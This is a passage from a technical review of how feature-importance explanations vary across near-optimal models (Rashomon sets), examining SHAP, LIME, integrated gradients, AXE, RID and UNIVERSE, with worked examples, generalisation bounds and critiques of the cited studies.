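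If the model class doesn't limit the weights, good models in a Rashomon set can give an irrelevant feature any importance. For example, the model k(x1 − x2) also predicts zero for every real row, whatever k is, but the importance of x1 in it is 2k². A high maximum importance across the set is therefore evidence of an association with the outcome only under further conditions. Ewald and colleagues prove that one sufficient condition is for the feature to be independent of the other features once the outcome is known.

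An attribution can also miss a feature that matters. Suppose x1 affects how widely the outcome varies but not its average. The best model under squared error predicts the average and ignores x1, so the importance of x1 is zero. If the loss also rewarded predicting the spread, a model that did so could show that x1 matters. The choice of loss therefore affects both what an attribution can detect and which models belong to the Rashomon set.

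### Identical models should have identical scores

Implementation invariance means that two models that give the same output for every possible input get the same attributions, however they are built. Permutation importance, SHAP and LIME use only predictions, so they have this property if the analyst uses the same random draws for both models. Integrated gradients also has it because it uses the slope of the output with respect to the input, and Li and colleagues explain that the chain rule gives the same slope whatever intermediate steps a network takes.

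LRP can violate it, depending on the rule for dividing relevance. Here are two small networks without activation functions that both compute f = x1:

- Network A passes x1 straight to the output.
- Network B has two hidden units, h1 = x1 + x2 and h2 = x2, and its output is h1 − h2.

For a row where x1 and x2 are both 1, each network outputs 1. One common rule passes relevance back only through positive contributions. In network A, it assigns all the relevance to x1. In network B, h1 contributes 2 and h2 contributes −1, so the rule assigns all the relevance to h1 and then splits it equally, giving x1 and x2 scores of 0.5 each, although the output never depends on x2. A rule that also counts negative contributions would give the correct scores for both networks, 1 for x1 and 0 for x2.

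This affects functional redundancy, which Li and colleagues define by attributions alone. Under the positive-only rule, the two networks have different attributions, so a sampler would keep both as separate explanations. The range of attributions for each feature would be 0.5 wide and the FER would be 1, even though both networks compute the same function. Gini importance has the same problem with decision trees that compute the same function but split on features in a different order.

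Invariance is also a limitation, because a method that depends only on outputs can't show that two networks compute the same function in different ways internally. "Models that work differently" therefore has to mean models whose outputs differ for at least one input, which need not occur in the data. The copied-feature models agree on every real row but not on the shuffled ones, so they count as different functions and can have different scores.

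### Agreement between networks as the tolerance grows

*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* studies pools of 100 networks trained on three tabular and two image datasets. The networks in a pool differed in their starting weights, the order of their training data, which units dropout randomly switched off, or all three. The study kept the networks whose accuracy was within a set tolerance of the best, using tolerances from 0.1 to 3 percentage points.

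They then compared attributions for pairs of networks that predicted the same class for the same input. They measured top-k overlap, which at k = 10% is the share of one network's top 10% of features that also appear in the other's top 10%. The attributions came from integrated gradients, LRP, plain gradients and occlusion, which hides part of the input and measures the change in the prediction.

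On the image datasets, the overlap barely changed as the tolerance grew, and the trends were similar for all four methods. The paper concludes that the choice of tolerance has little practical effect on the explanations.

That conclusion is probably too strong. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, accuracy averaged about 93% with a standard deviation of only 0.2 to 0.3 points. Almost every network was in the set at a small tolerance, so raising the tolerance added hardly any models. The networks also came from ordinary training, not from a search for the most extreme attributions the loss limit allows. An average over pairs of models can stay flat while the range widens, because the range depends only on the most extreme models.

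On the tabular data, attributions generally overlapped less between networks with different starting weights than between networks that differed only in data order or dropout. All four methods give the same answer every time for a given network and settings, and the researchers scored every pool in the same way, so the lower overlap must come from the networks.

The paper suggests that chance agreement is more likely on the colour images of CIFAR-10, where the top 10% contains about 307 values. However, two random selections of 10% share 10% of their members on average regardless of their size, and selecting more values only makes the overlap less variable.

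Top-k overlap also ignores the size of the scores. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear model with coefficients of 0.7 and 0.3 and one with 0.5 and 0.3. The features have the same ranking in both models, so a rank-based measure can't distinguish them, even though the first feature has relatively less weight in the second model. An FER over the coefficients would record the difference of 0.2.

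### Testing SHAP and LIME without knowing the right answer

Low agreement between explanations doesn't show whether the models differ or the explanations are wrong. A metamorphic test can help even when the correct explanation is unknown, because it checks a relationship that ought to hold when the input changes. For example, shifting a more important feature should change the prediction more.

Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, trained 85 models from six families on each of two datasets. They kept those with a mean squared error within 15% of the best. For California house prices, this left 16 models, all of them boosted trees. For the quality of red wines, it left 27, of which 16 were forests and 11 were boosted trees. They explained each set once with SHAP and once with LIME. The table gives the share of cases that violated each expected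 relationship:

| Expected relationship | Houses, SHAP | Houses, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting the top feature changes the prediction more than shifting the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| If two models share a top feature, shifting it moves both predictions the same way | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| If two models have different top features, each is more sensitive to its own than the other model is | 76% | 72% | 66% | Too few cases |
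| Features with very low scores have little effect | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| The effects of the top two features are in proportion to their scores | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

With SHAP, the top-ranked feature differed between two models in 10% of comparisons on the house data and 12% on the wine data. With LIME, it differed in 3% and under 1%. Both methods were applied to the same models and rows, so the difference between their results comes entirely from the explanation method. Spieker and colleagues leave open whether one feature really dominates or LIME makes different models look alike. Some similarity between the models is expected because several differed only in their random seed.

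When SHAP named different top features, the models' sensitivities usually did not match the explanations. The observed violation rates for the third relationship are not far from the 75% expected if each of its two halves held independently with a 50% chance. Spieker and colleagues conclude that differences between explanations often come from the explainer rather than the models.

The third relationship is a poor test of this, though, because correct explanations can violate it. Suppose that a small shift in each feature changes two models' predictions as follows:

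| | Effect of x1 | Effect of x2 | Top feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.0 | 0.9 | x1 |
| Model B | 1.1 | 1.2 | x2 |

Both top features are right, but the pair counts as a violation because model B is more sensitive than model A to x1. The test compares sensitivities between models, while an attribution ranks features within one model.

The tests may also favour LIME because they measure slopes. In the linear model 2·x1 + x2, with both features centred on zero, a row where x1 is 0.1 and x2 is 1 gets SHAP scores of 0.2 for x1 and 1 for x2. The score for x1 is low because x1 is close to its average and has hardly moved the prediction. Shifting each feature by 1 changes the prediction by 2 for x1 and by 1 for x2, so SHAP fails the test even though its scores are right for what it measures. If LIME reports slopes, its scores are 2 and 1 and it passes. This could explain some of LIME's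 advantage in the last row of the house data.

The results support caution about the size and order of the scores. Roughly 30% of the features that SHAP or LIME marked as nearly irrelevant affected the prediction or the explanation by more than the allowed amount. On the wine data, the sizes of the scores were out of proportion to the features' effects in about 70% of cases. FER adds up differences in the sizes of scores, so it has the same problem.

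### When two models agree on all the real data

SHAP and LIME both query a model on artificial rows, where two models that make the same predictions on real rows may differ. Slack and colleagues started with models that decided by race or gender alone. They replaced each one with a model that made nearly the same decisions on real rows but used an irrelevant feature on artificial rows like those SHAP or LIME creates. The replacement belongs to the same Rashomon set as the original, but SHAP or LIME can attribute its decisions to the irrelevant feature.

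The lower end of a sampled range would then be misleading. If race has a score near zero in the replacement model, an analyst may conclude that a model can perform well without using race, even though the replacement uses it for every real person.

Rawal and colleagues tested whether AXE, a measure of explanation quality from their earlier paper *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025), could detect false explanations of this kind. AXE scores an explanation in four steps:

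1. For each row, take the features that the explanation ranks highest.
2. Find the real rows with the most similar values for those features.
3. Use the model's predictions for those rows to guess its prediction for the row in question.
4. Count how often the guess is right.

AXE never runs the model on artificial rows. The comparison included two other measures, which shift either the important or the unimportant features and record how much the prediction changes. In each of ten cases, across datasets on credit, reoffending and crime, a measure had to give the explanation that named race or gender a better score than any explanation that named a decoy.

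| Measure | Failures in 10 cases | COMPAS example: race | COMPAS example: decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AXE | 0 | 0.968 | 0.761 |
| Shift the important features | 3 | 0.006 | 0.035 |
| Shift the unimportant features (sign reversed) | 7 | −0.091 | −0.077 |

Higher scores are better in all three rows. The COMPAS example uses a model built to mislead SHAP with one decoy, and only AXE scored the true explanation higher.

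This is strong evidence that a false explanation can score well when inputs are shifted. It was an easy test for AXE, though, because each model used a single feature on real rows, and Rawal and colleagues wrote the competing explanations by hand instead of taking them from SHAP or LIME. AXE works less well when features overlap. In the copied-feature example, the real rows most similar in x1 are also the most similar in x2, so AXE gives "x1 matters" and "x2 matters" the same score for every w. If a postcode predicted a lender's decisions as well as race did, AXE could not show which of the two the lender's model used.

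Rawal and colleagues intend part of this, since one of their principles is that explanations of real rows should not depend on what a model does elsewhere. Applied strictly, this principle removes the whole disagreement between the copied-feature models, just as the second form of SHAP does. That suits an analyst who wants to know what information the decisions reflect, but the explanations then don't show that the models would behave very differently if the two columns stopped matching, perhaps because one of the sensors failed.

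### How much of a range comes from the method

Random error in SHAP or LIME scores widens the range of scores just as random shuffling does, and the effect grows with the number of scores. If the error follows a normal distribution, 100 scores of the same model will typically span about 5 standard deviations, and 1,000 scores about 6.5.

Suppose the true scores of 100 models have a standard deviation of 0.03, and the method adds independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.04. The reported scores then have a standard deviation of √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05. Their typical range is 0.25, compared with 0.15 without the error, so the error accounts for two-fifths of the reported range.

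Older measurements show that the error can be far larger than this. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, explained the same predictions of the same networks ten times. One method they used was KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that samples combinations of features. On breast cancer data with 30 features, the average distance between its repeated explanations was about 83,000 with 25 samples, 0.45 with 50 and 0.21 with 125. The first figure is probably so large because KernelSHAP fits one coefficient per feature, so 25 samples give it fewer equations than unknowns. Yet 25 was the default in the software they used. LIME's distance fell from 0.05 with 25 samples to 0.02 with 125.

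Müller and colleagues also found that some networks needed several times as many samples as others before their explanations settled, so an analyst who checks for noise only on the reference model may underestimate it for the other sampled models. Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023) found in *Can we Agree?* that SHAP explanations of different near-optimal models varied widely with fewer than 128 training rows and converged as the number of rows grew.

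More computation reduces random error but does not remove the effect of a method's settings. Integrated gradients scores, for example, depend on the baseline value b even when they are computed exactly. For a row where both features are 1, the copied-feature models give x1 a score of w(1 − b). Across these models, the scores range from 0 to 1 with a baseline of 0, and from 0 to 2 with a baseline of −1. With a baseline of 1, every model gives x1 a score of 0, so the disagreement disappears.

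The choice of attribution method can even reverse a score's sign. When Rawal and colleagues explained one network's prediction that a person had diabetes, SHAP scored body mass index as evidence against the prediction, while LIME and integrated gradients scored it as evidence in favour. Pooling such scores would give a range that includes zero, even though they all come from one model. This supports Li and colleagues' condition that a sampler use one attribution method throughout.

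With exact permutation importance, or integrated gradients at a fixed baseline, scores differ across near-optimal models only because the models' outputs differ. The method still determines how wide the range of scores is and whether behaviour on feature combinations that cannot occur counts. With sampled SHAP or LIME, some of the width is random error, and how much depends on the models and the number of samples. An analyst can estimate this error by scoring several of the sampled models repeatedly, including those at the ends of the range. Recomputing the range with another reasonable baseline or another way of filling in missing features would then show how much the conclusion depends on these settings.

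## Whether the explanations hold beyond the training data

Scoring the same models repeatedly on the same rows shows how noisy an attribution method is, but not whether the range of attributions would be similar on other rows. A sampler can meet both requirements, accepting any reference model and any loss, wasting no search and returning no duplicates, and still report a range that holds only for the data it used.

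Theorem 3 in the preprint by Li and colleagues shows that the models a sampler finds are a subset of the full Rashomon set. The preprint calls these models the "empirical" Rashomon set, which can make the theorem look like a result about generalisation, but it doesn't show that models with a low loss on the data also do well in the population.

An analyst who wants an explanation to hold beyond the training data may mean any of three things. The range may need to hold for the population the data came from. It may need to be similar when a colleague computes it on a new sample from that population. Or it may need to hold even if the population changes.

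### From the sample to the population

The range in the population can be wider than the range in the sample for two reasons. A model that is good in the population may do badly on the sample and miss the loss limit, and its importance scores on the sample may differ from its true ones. Fisher and colleagues allow for both by enlarging first the tolerance and then the interval. The enlarged tolerance is

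ε_out = ε + 2 × B_ref × √( ln(3/δ) ÷ 2n )

where n is the number of rows, δ is the accepted chance of failure, and B_ref is the most by which a model's loss on one row can differ from the reference's. Their Theorem 4 then gives

P( highest importance in the population over R(ε) > highest importance in the sample over R(ε_out) + Q ) ≤ δ

and the same holds for the lowest importance with Q subtracted. For importance as a ratio,

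Q = B_switch ÷ b_orig − ( B_switch − B_ind × √(ln(6/δ) ÷ n) ) ÷ ( b_orig + B_ind × √(ln(6/δ) ÷ 2n) )

Here B_ind is the largest possible loss on one row, B_switch is the largest average loss after shuffling, and b_orig is the smallest average loss before it. For importance as a difference, the same argument gives a simpler term that doesn't need b_orig:

Q = B_ind × ( √(ln(6/δ) ÷ n) + √(ln(6/δ) ÷ 2n) )

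To see how large these corrections are, take a classifier judged by its error rate, so that B_ref, B_ind and B_switch are all 1. Let b_orig be 0.1 and δ be 0.05:

| Rows | Added to the tolerance | Added to each end, ratio | Added to each end, difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.090 | 3.75 | 0.118 |
| 10,000 | 0.029 | 1.53 | 0.037 |
| 100,000 | 0.009 | 0.53 | 0.012 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 0.17 | 0.004 |

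Each end of the interval holds with a probability of at least 95%, and both hold together with a probability of at least 90%. With 10,000 rows, if the highest ratio in the enlarged set is 2, an analyst can claim only that the population's highest ratio is at most 3.53. Fisher and colleagues call such intervals impractically large and use the theorems only to argue that the sample range is a sensible estimate.

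Theorem 4 needs no term for the size of the model class, even though a bigger class offers more chances to overfit, because its proof follows only two models, those with the highest and lowest importance in the population. These models are not chosen using the sample, so selecting them can't overfit it. A bigger class still widens the result, because more models fit inside the enlarged set.

Class size does matter for the opposite error, a sample range that is too wide. Among enough models, some will have a low loss by luck, and some will seem to rely on a feature more than they do. To rule this out, Fisher and colleagues need a bound that holds for every model at once. They measure the size of the class by its covering number N, the fewest models needed so that every model in the class has nearly the same losses as one of them, to within an average of r. Theorem 5 uses N to limit the error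 in the importance of all the models together, and Theorem 6 shrinks the tolerance:

ε_in = ε − 2 × B_ref × √( ln(4N/δ) ÷ 2n ) − 2r

With probability at least 1 − δ, the population's highest importance is no lower than the sample's highest importance over this smaller set minus another error term that also grows with N.

In a finite class, N is at most the number of models and r can be close to zero. With 10,000 rows and the same δ, the tolerance shrinks by 0.048 for a thousand models and by 0.071 for a billion, because the reduction depends on N only through its logarithm. A billion is roughly the number of trees of depth up to 3 on ten yes-or-no features, counting trees with different leaf labels as different. But a reduction of 0.071 is larger than a tolerance of 0.05. Only the reference and any models that beat it by at least 0.021 would remain, so the guaranteed part of the range could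 be empty.

### Why a sampler's highest score is not enough

Theorem 4 requires the highest importance over the whole enlarged set. A sampler gives only the highest importance among the models it found, which may be much lower, and adding Q to it doesn't restore the guarantee.

In the linear example with a correlation of 0.9, rescaling x1 alone gave a range less than a quarter as wide as the true one. With unlimited data, both corrections shrink to zero, but the gap between the two ranges remains because the search still leaves out the same directions.

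The same limitation applies to quantities that depend on the model alone, such as a coefficient or the prediction for one person. For these, Fisher and colleagues prove in Proposition 7 that enlarging the tolerance is enough, with ln(2/δ) in place of ln(3/δ) and no Q. But the analyst still has to find the lowest and highest values over the entire enlarged set.

### Fresh samples and the Rashomon Importance Distribution

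Even a complete search can give different answers on different samples. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this with Monk 3, an artificial dataset whose labels follow a known rule based on three of six features, except for 5% that are wrong. Across 500 bootstrap samples drawn from 124 rows, the number of good trees ranged from ten to over ten thousand.

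The importance of X2, a feature in the true rule, was just as unstable. On one copy it ranged from −0.1 to 0.33, so some good trees did not need X2. On another it ranged from 0.33 to 0.36, so every good tree relied on it.

Monk 3 is a hard case because it is so small. One row out of 124 changes the error rate by 0.8 percentage points, which could move many trees across the loss limit at once. Results from larger samples should vary less, but the experiment shows that two analysts who both searched carefully could reach opposite conclusions.

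The remedy replaces the range with a distribution:

1. Draw a bootstrap copy of the data.
2. Find every model in its Rashomon set.
3. Calculate the feature's importance in each of these models, using the same copy.
4. For any value k, find the share of the models that give the feature an importance of at most k.
5. Repeat this for B copies and average the shares.

The result, the Rashomon Importance Distribution (RID), is

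RID(k) = (1 ÷ B) × Σ_b ( models in set b with importance ≤ k ÷ all models in set b )

Suppose three copies have 10, 100 and 10,000 good models, and the shares of those models that give a feature an importance of zero or less are 40%, 50% and 90%. The average share is 60%, so the feature has a 40% chance of an importance above zero. Pooling all 10,110 models would instead put about 90% at or below zero, because nearly all of them come from the third copy.

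Donnelly and colleagues prove that RID(k) is within t of its value for infinitely many copies, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, if

B ≥ ln(2/δ) ÷ 2t²

The paper gives 471 as the number of copies needed for an error of 0.075 with 90% confidence. By its formula, 267 copies are enough for that, and 471 are enough for 99% confidence at the same error.

This bound covers only the error from drawing a limited number of copies. All the copies come from the same original rows, so if those rows are unrepresentative, the copies will be too, however many are drawn.

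To connect RID with the process that generated the data, Donnelly and colleagues must also assume that if the losses of the good models are distributed like those of the true process, their importance scores are too. They argue that this is realistic for linear and additive models, but it fails for the copied feature. If the true process uses x1, the importance of x1 is 2 in that process but anywhere from 0 to 2 in models with exactly the same loss, so resampling cannot determine which copy the process uses.

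In tests on artificial data from four processes with 28 features between them, RID separated the features that affected the outcome from those that didn't, as did four other methods. A harder test was whether an interval built from one training set would contain each feature's importance under the true process on 500 new datasets. The RID interval did so 95% of the time, whereas each of the competing methods missed almost every time for at least one feature.

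Donnelly and colleagues also generated 50 independent datasets from each process and measured the overlap between the intervals as a share of their combined span. On the noisy processes, the median was 0.69 for RID and below 0.55 for both model class reliance and the variable importance cloud. If two intervals have equal width, an overlap of 0.69 means one is shifted by about 18% of that width, compared with about 29% for an overlap of 0.55. This is a real improvement, although wide intervals tend to score higher on this measure.

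Donnelly and colleagues used 14,614 HIV-infected cells and 738 bootstrap copies to look for genes that predict high levels of the virus's RNA. The gene LINC00486 came first, with a 78.4% chance of an importance above zero, but its model class reliance included zero in 96.2% of the copies. Both figures can be right because most good trees used the gene, but nearly every copy had at least one good tree that didn't need it. They describe their result as strong evidence that the gene is necessary for good models, which the 96.2% figure contradicts. It would be fair to say that the gene is usually important.

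The cells also came from only two donors. Resampling cells imitates collecting more cells from those two people, so it can't show how much the result would vary from patient to patient.

### Variables that nobody measured

A range can also mislead when an important variable is missing from the data altogether. Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2026), in *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, use Rashomon sets to bound a feature's importance in the process that includes the missing variable. Their appendix has a small example, in which all eight combinations of x1, x2 and the unmeasured U are equally likely:

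| x1 | x2 | y if U = 0 | y if U = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Someone who could see U would predict y perfectly, and shuffling x1 would raise the error rate to 50%, so the true importance of x1 is 0.5. Without U, the best possible error rate is 25%. Four models achieve it, because either prediction is equally accurate in the two rows where x2 is 1. Shuffling x1 raises the error rate to 50% in all four, so each gives x1 an importance of 0.25, half the true value, even though the Rashomon set is complete and the data are unlimited.

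The method, UNIVERSE, starts from sub-models. A sub-model is the true process with U fixed at one value, which makes it a function of the measured features alone. Here the sub-models are "y equals x1" and "y is 1 if x1 and x2 differ". The user supplies a limit ε_unobs on the loss that any sub-model has across the whole population, which is 0.25 in this example. Every sub-model in the class then belongs to the Rashomon set of models with a loss of up to ε_unobs. (This is a limit on the loss itself, not an amount added to a reference's loss.)

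The sample set needs a looser limit, ε_unobs + ε_n + λ_sup. The last term is the largest complexity penalty in the class, and the middle one allows for chance:

ε_n = (largest loss − smallest loss) × √( ln(C/δ) ÷ 2n )

where C is at least the number of models in the population set. Under Theorem 3 of Donnelly and colleagues, the true importance of a feature lies, with a probability of at least 1 − (δ + γ), between

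lowest importance in the sample set − τ − α

and

highest importance in the sample set + τ + α

The margin α covers the error in measuring importance, though the error may exceed α with probability γ. The margin τ, called VI-drift, is the most that a variable's importance in a sub-model can differ between people with that sub-model's value of U and everyone else. In the example, x1 has an importance of 0.5 in the sub-model "y equals x1" when U is 0, and of 0 when U is 1, so τ is 0.5. With unlimited data and no complexity penalty, the interval runs from −0.25 to 0.75. It contains the true value but also zero, so the analyst could no longer say that x1 matters.

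The theorem requires strong assumptions. The model class must contain every sub-model, and the user must know upper limits for ε_unobs and τ. The user can't get either limit from the data, because both describe a variable that nobody recorded.

Donnelly and colleagues tested the method on four datasets (COMPAS, student dropout, credit risk and wine quality), altered so that each feature's true importance was known. They split each dataset in two, fitted a tree to each half using different features, replaced the outcomes with the trees' predictions and hid which half each row came from. The intervals contained the true importance in more than the required 80% of trials. The trials used the true values of ε_unobs and τ, so they confirm the mathematics more than they show how the method performs when a user has to guess those values. For C, they used an estimate of the Rashomon set's size, and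 with that estimate Donnelly and colleagues guarantee coverage only as the sample grows.

The intervals can be wider than the theory suggests. The second half of Theorem 1 can't be right in general. It says the looser sample set will probably contain no model from outside the population set, but a model whose true loss is ε_n/2 above the population limit is outside that set, and its sample loss will usually be below the looser limit. The printed proof puts a lower bound on the probability that the sample set includes an outside model, but the claim needs an upper bound. The error doesn't affect coverage, since extra models only widen the interval.

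In Donnelly and colleagues' credit-risk example, every near-optimal tree relied on the external risk estimate, a score that lenders often pay for. The best tree had an error rate of 29%. With τ set to zero, the lower bound on the score's importance reached zero once sub-models could have an error rate of 32%, about a tenth higher than the best tree's. They conclude that other features "could easily replace" the score, but the calculation shows only that these data can't rule out such a replacement, which someone would still have to find.

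### When the population changes

A small change in the population has a limited effect on the range of importance. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, show that near-optimal models remain near-optimal after a small shift in the inputs if the tolerance is slightly larger. Their result concerns loss, but a simple calculation with error rates extends the idea to importance. If 1% of a population is replaced by different people, the gap between a model's error rate and the reference's changes by at most 0.02. The model's permutation importance, measured as a difference in error rates, changes by at most 0.03, because shuffling combines values from two people. The new population's range at tolerance ε therefore lies inside the old population's range at tolerance ε + 0.02, widened by 0.03 at each end. As with Theorem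 4, this requires the range over the whole Rashomon set, not just a sample of it.

Larger changes can separate models that were indistinguishable before. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) studied a simulated taxi that must collect and deliver passengers before its fuel runs out. They calculated an optimal policy (a rule for choosing an action in each situation) for completing five jobs and trained 100 neural networks to imitate it, changing only the random seed.

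A taxi can succeed or fail by chance, so watching a few trips wouldn't prove that two policies behave alike. Gross and colleagues computed every state that each policy could reach and the probability of every move between those states. Of the 100 policies, 82 behaved identically and always completed five jobs. But their feature rankings differed when based on how much a small change in each input affects the network's output. For example, fuel ranked second and the taxi's horizontal position third or fourth for some policies, while the position ranked second and fuel third for others.

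They then asked five of these policies to complete more jobs than in training. The table gives the probability of completing all of them:

| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs | 9 or 10 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.176 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 0.875 | 0.423 | 0.046 | 0 |
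| Majority vote | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An optimal policy completed all ten jobs every time, so the task was still possible. Gross and colleagues report that a majority vote does better than a policy picked at random. This is true for six and seven jobs but not for eight. They also allowed any action that at least one of the five policies would take, and found that a perfect route existed among those actions. This result is a best case, because something has to choose the right action at each step.

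The study shows that policies that behave identically in training can behave differently later, but not that the attributions could have predicted which policies would fail. If the policy numbers refer to the same policies in both of the paper's tables, policies 4 and 5 had the same ranking of inputs except that the taxi's two coordinates were swapped, yet their chances of completing seven jobs were 0.176 and 0.94. The number of jobs already done, the input most directly affected by the change, ranked only sixth to eighth out of ten in the policies listed.

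Permutation importance does predict how much a model's loss rises when a feature's values are replaced by unrelated ones with the same spread. In the copied-feature example, suppose the sensor behind x2 breaks and starts to record such values. The loss of the model w·x1 + (1 − w)·x2 rises by 2(1 − w)², which is exactly the importance of x2, since shuffling has the same effect. This importance ranges from 0 to 2 across the models, so the analyst's choice of model can change the added loss by as much as 2. The scores don't predict the effect of other kinds of change, such as a new relationship between x1 and the outcome.

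### What GRS would need to add

The easiest addition is a set of rows used neither to train the reference model nor in the search. Spieker and colleagues already judge membership on a validation set, and GRS could do the same, then measure importance on further unused rows. Multipliers can be applied directly to new rows, unlike masks fitted row by row. Using new rows also corrects a bias in the extremes, since the highest score in a search is probably due partly to chance.

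Checking the models on unused rows would support claims that a good model of a certain kind exists in the population. Suppose GRS returns 97 models and the analyst checks them all on 10,000 unused rows. With the cautious inequality behind Theorem 4, each model's measured error rate must be at least 0.039 below the limit to give 95% confidence in the whole list. A comparison that accounts for how rarely a model and the reference disagree requires a margin of only about 0.007 if their predictions differ on 4% of the rows.

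Claims about every good model would also need a limit on what the search missed, which Li and colleagues don't provide for GRS.

To test whether a range holds on fresh samples, an analyst could run GRS on many bootstrap copies and report how much each end moves. A purchased reference model can stay fixed, but one trained on the same data should be retrained on every copy, or the ranges will look steadier than they are. Averaging the sampled models as RID does would be a mistake, because the share of models that give a feature a particular importance reflects the search schedule rather than the Rashomon set. In the linear example with independent features, 9 of the 17 models give x1 an importance of exactly 8, only because the search left x1 alone while it rescaled x2 and because the reference is in the sample.

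UNIVERSE would be harder to combine with GRS because UNIVERSE needs a set that contains every sub-model. In the example with U, if the reference model is "y equals x1", no multiplier can turn it into the rule that compares x1 with x2.

The direct test for a changed population is to measure the sampled models' losses and importance scores using outcomes from the new setting. If outcomes aren't available yet, comparing the models' predictions on the new inputs can still reveal errors. For example, if two of the sampled models give different yes-or-no predictions for 30% of the new cases, at least one of them must be wrong on 15% or more of all the new cases.
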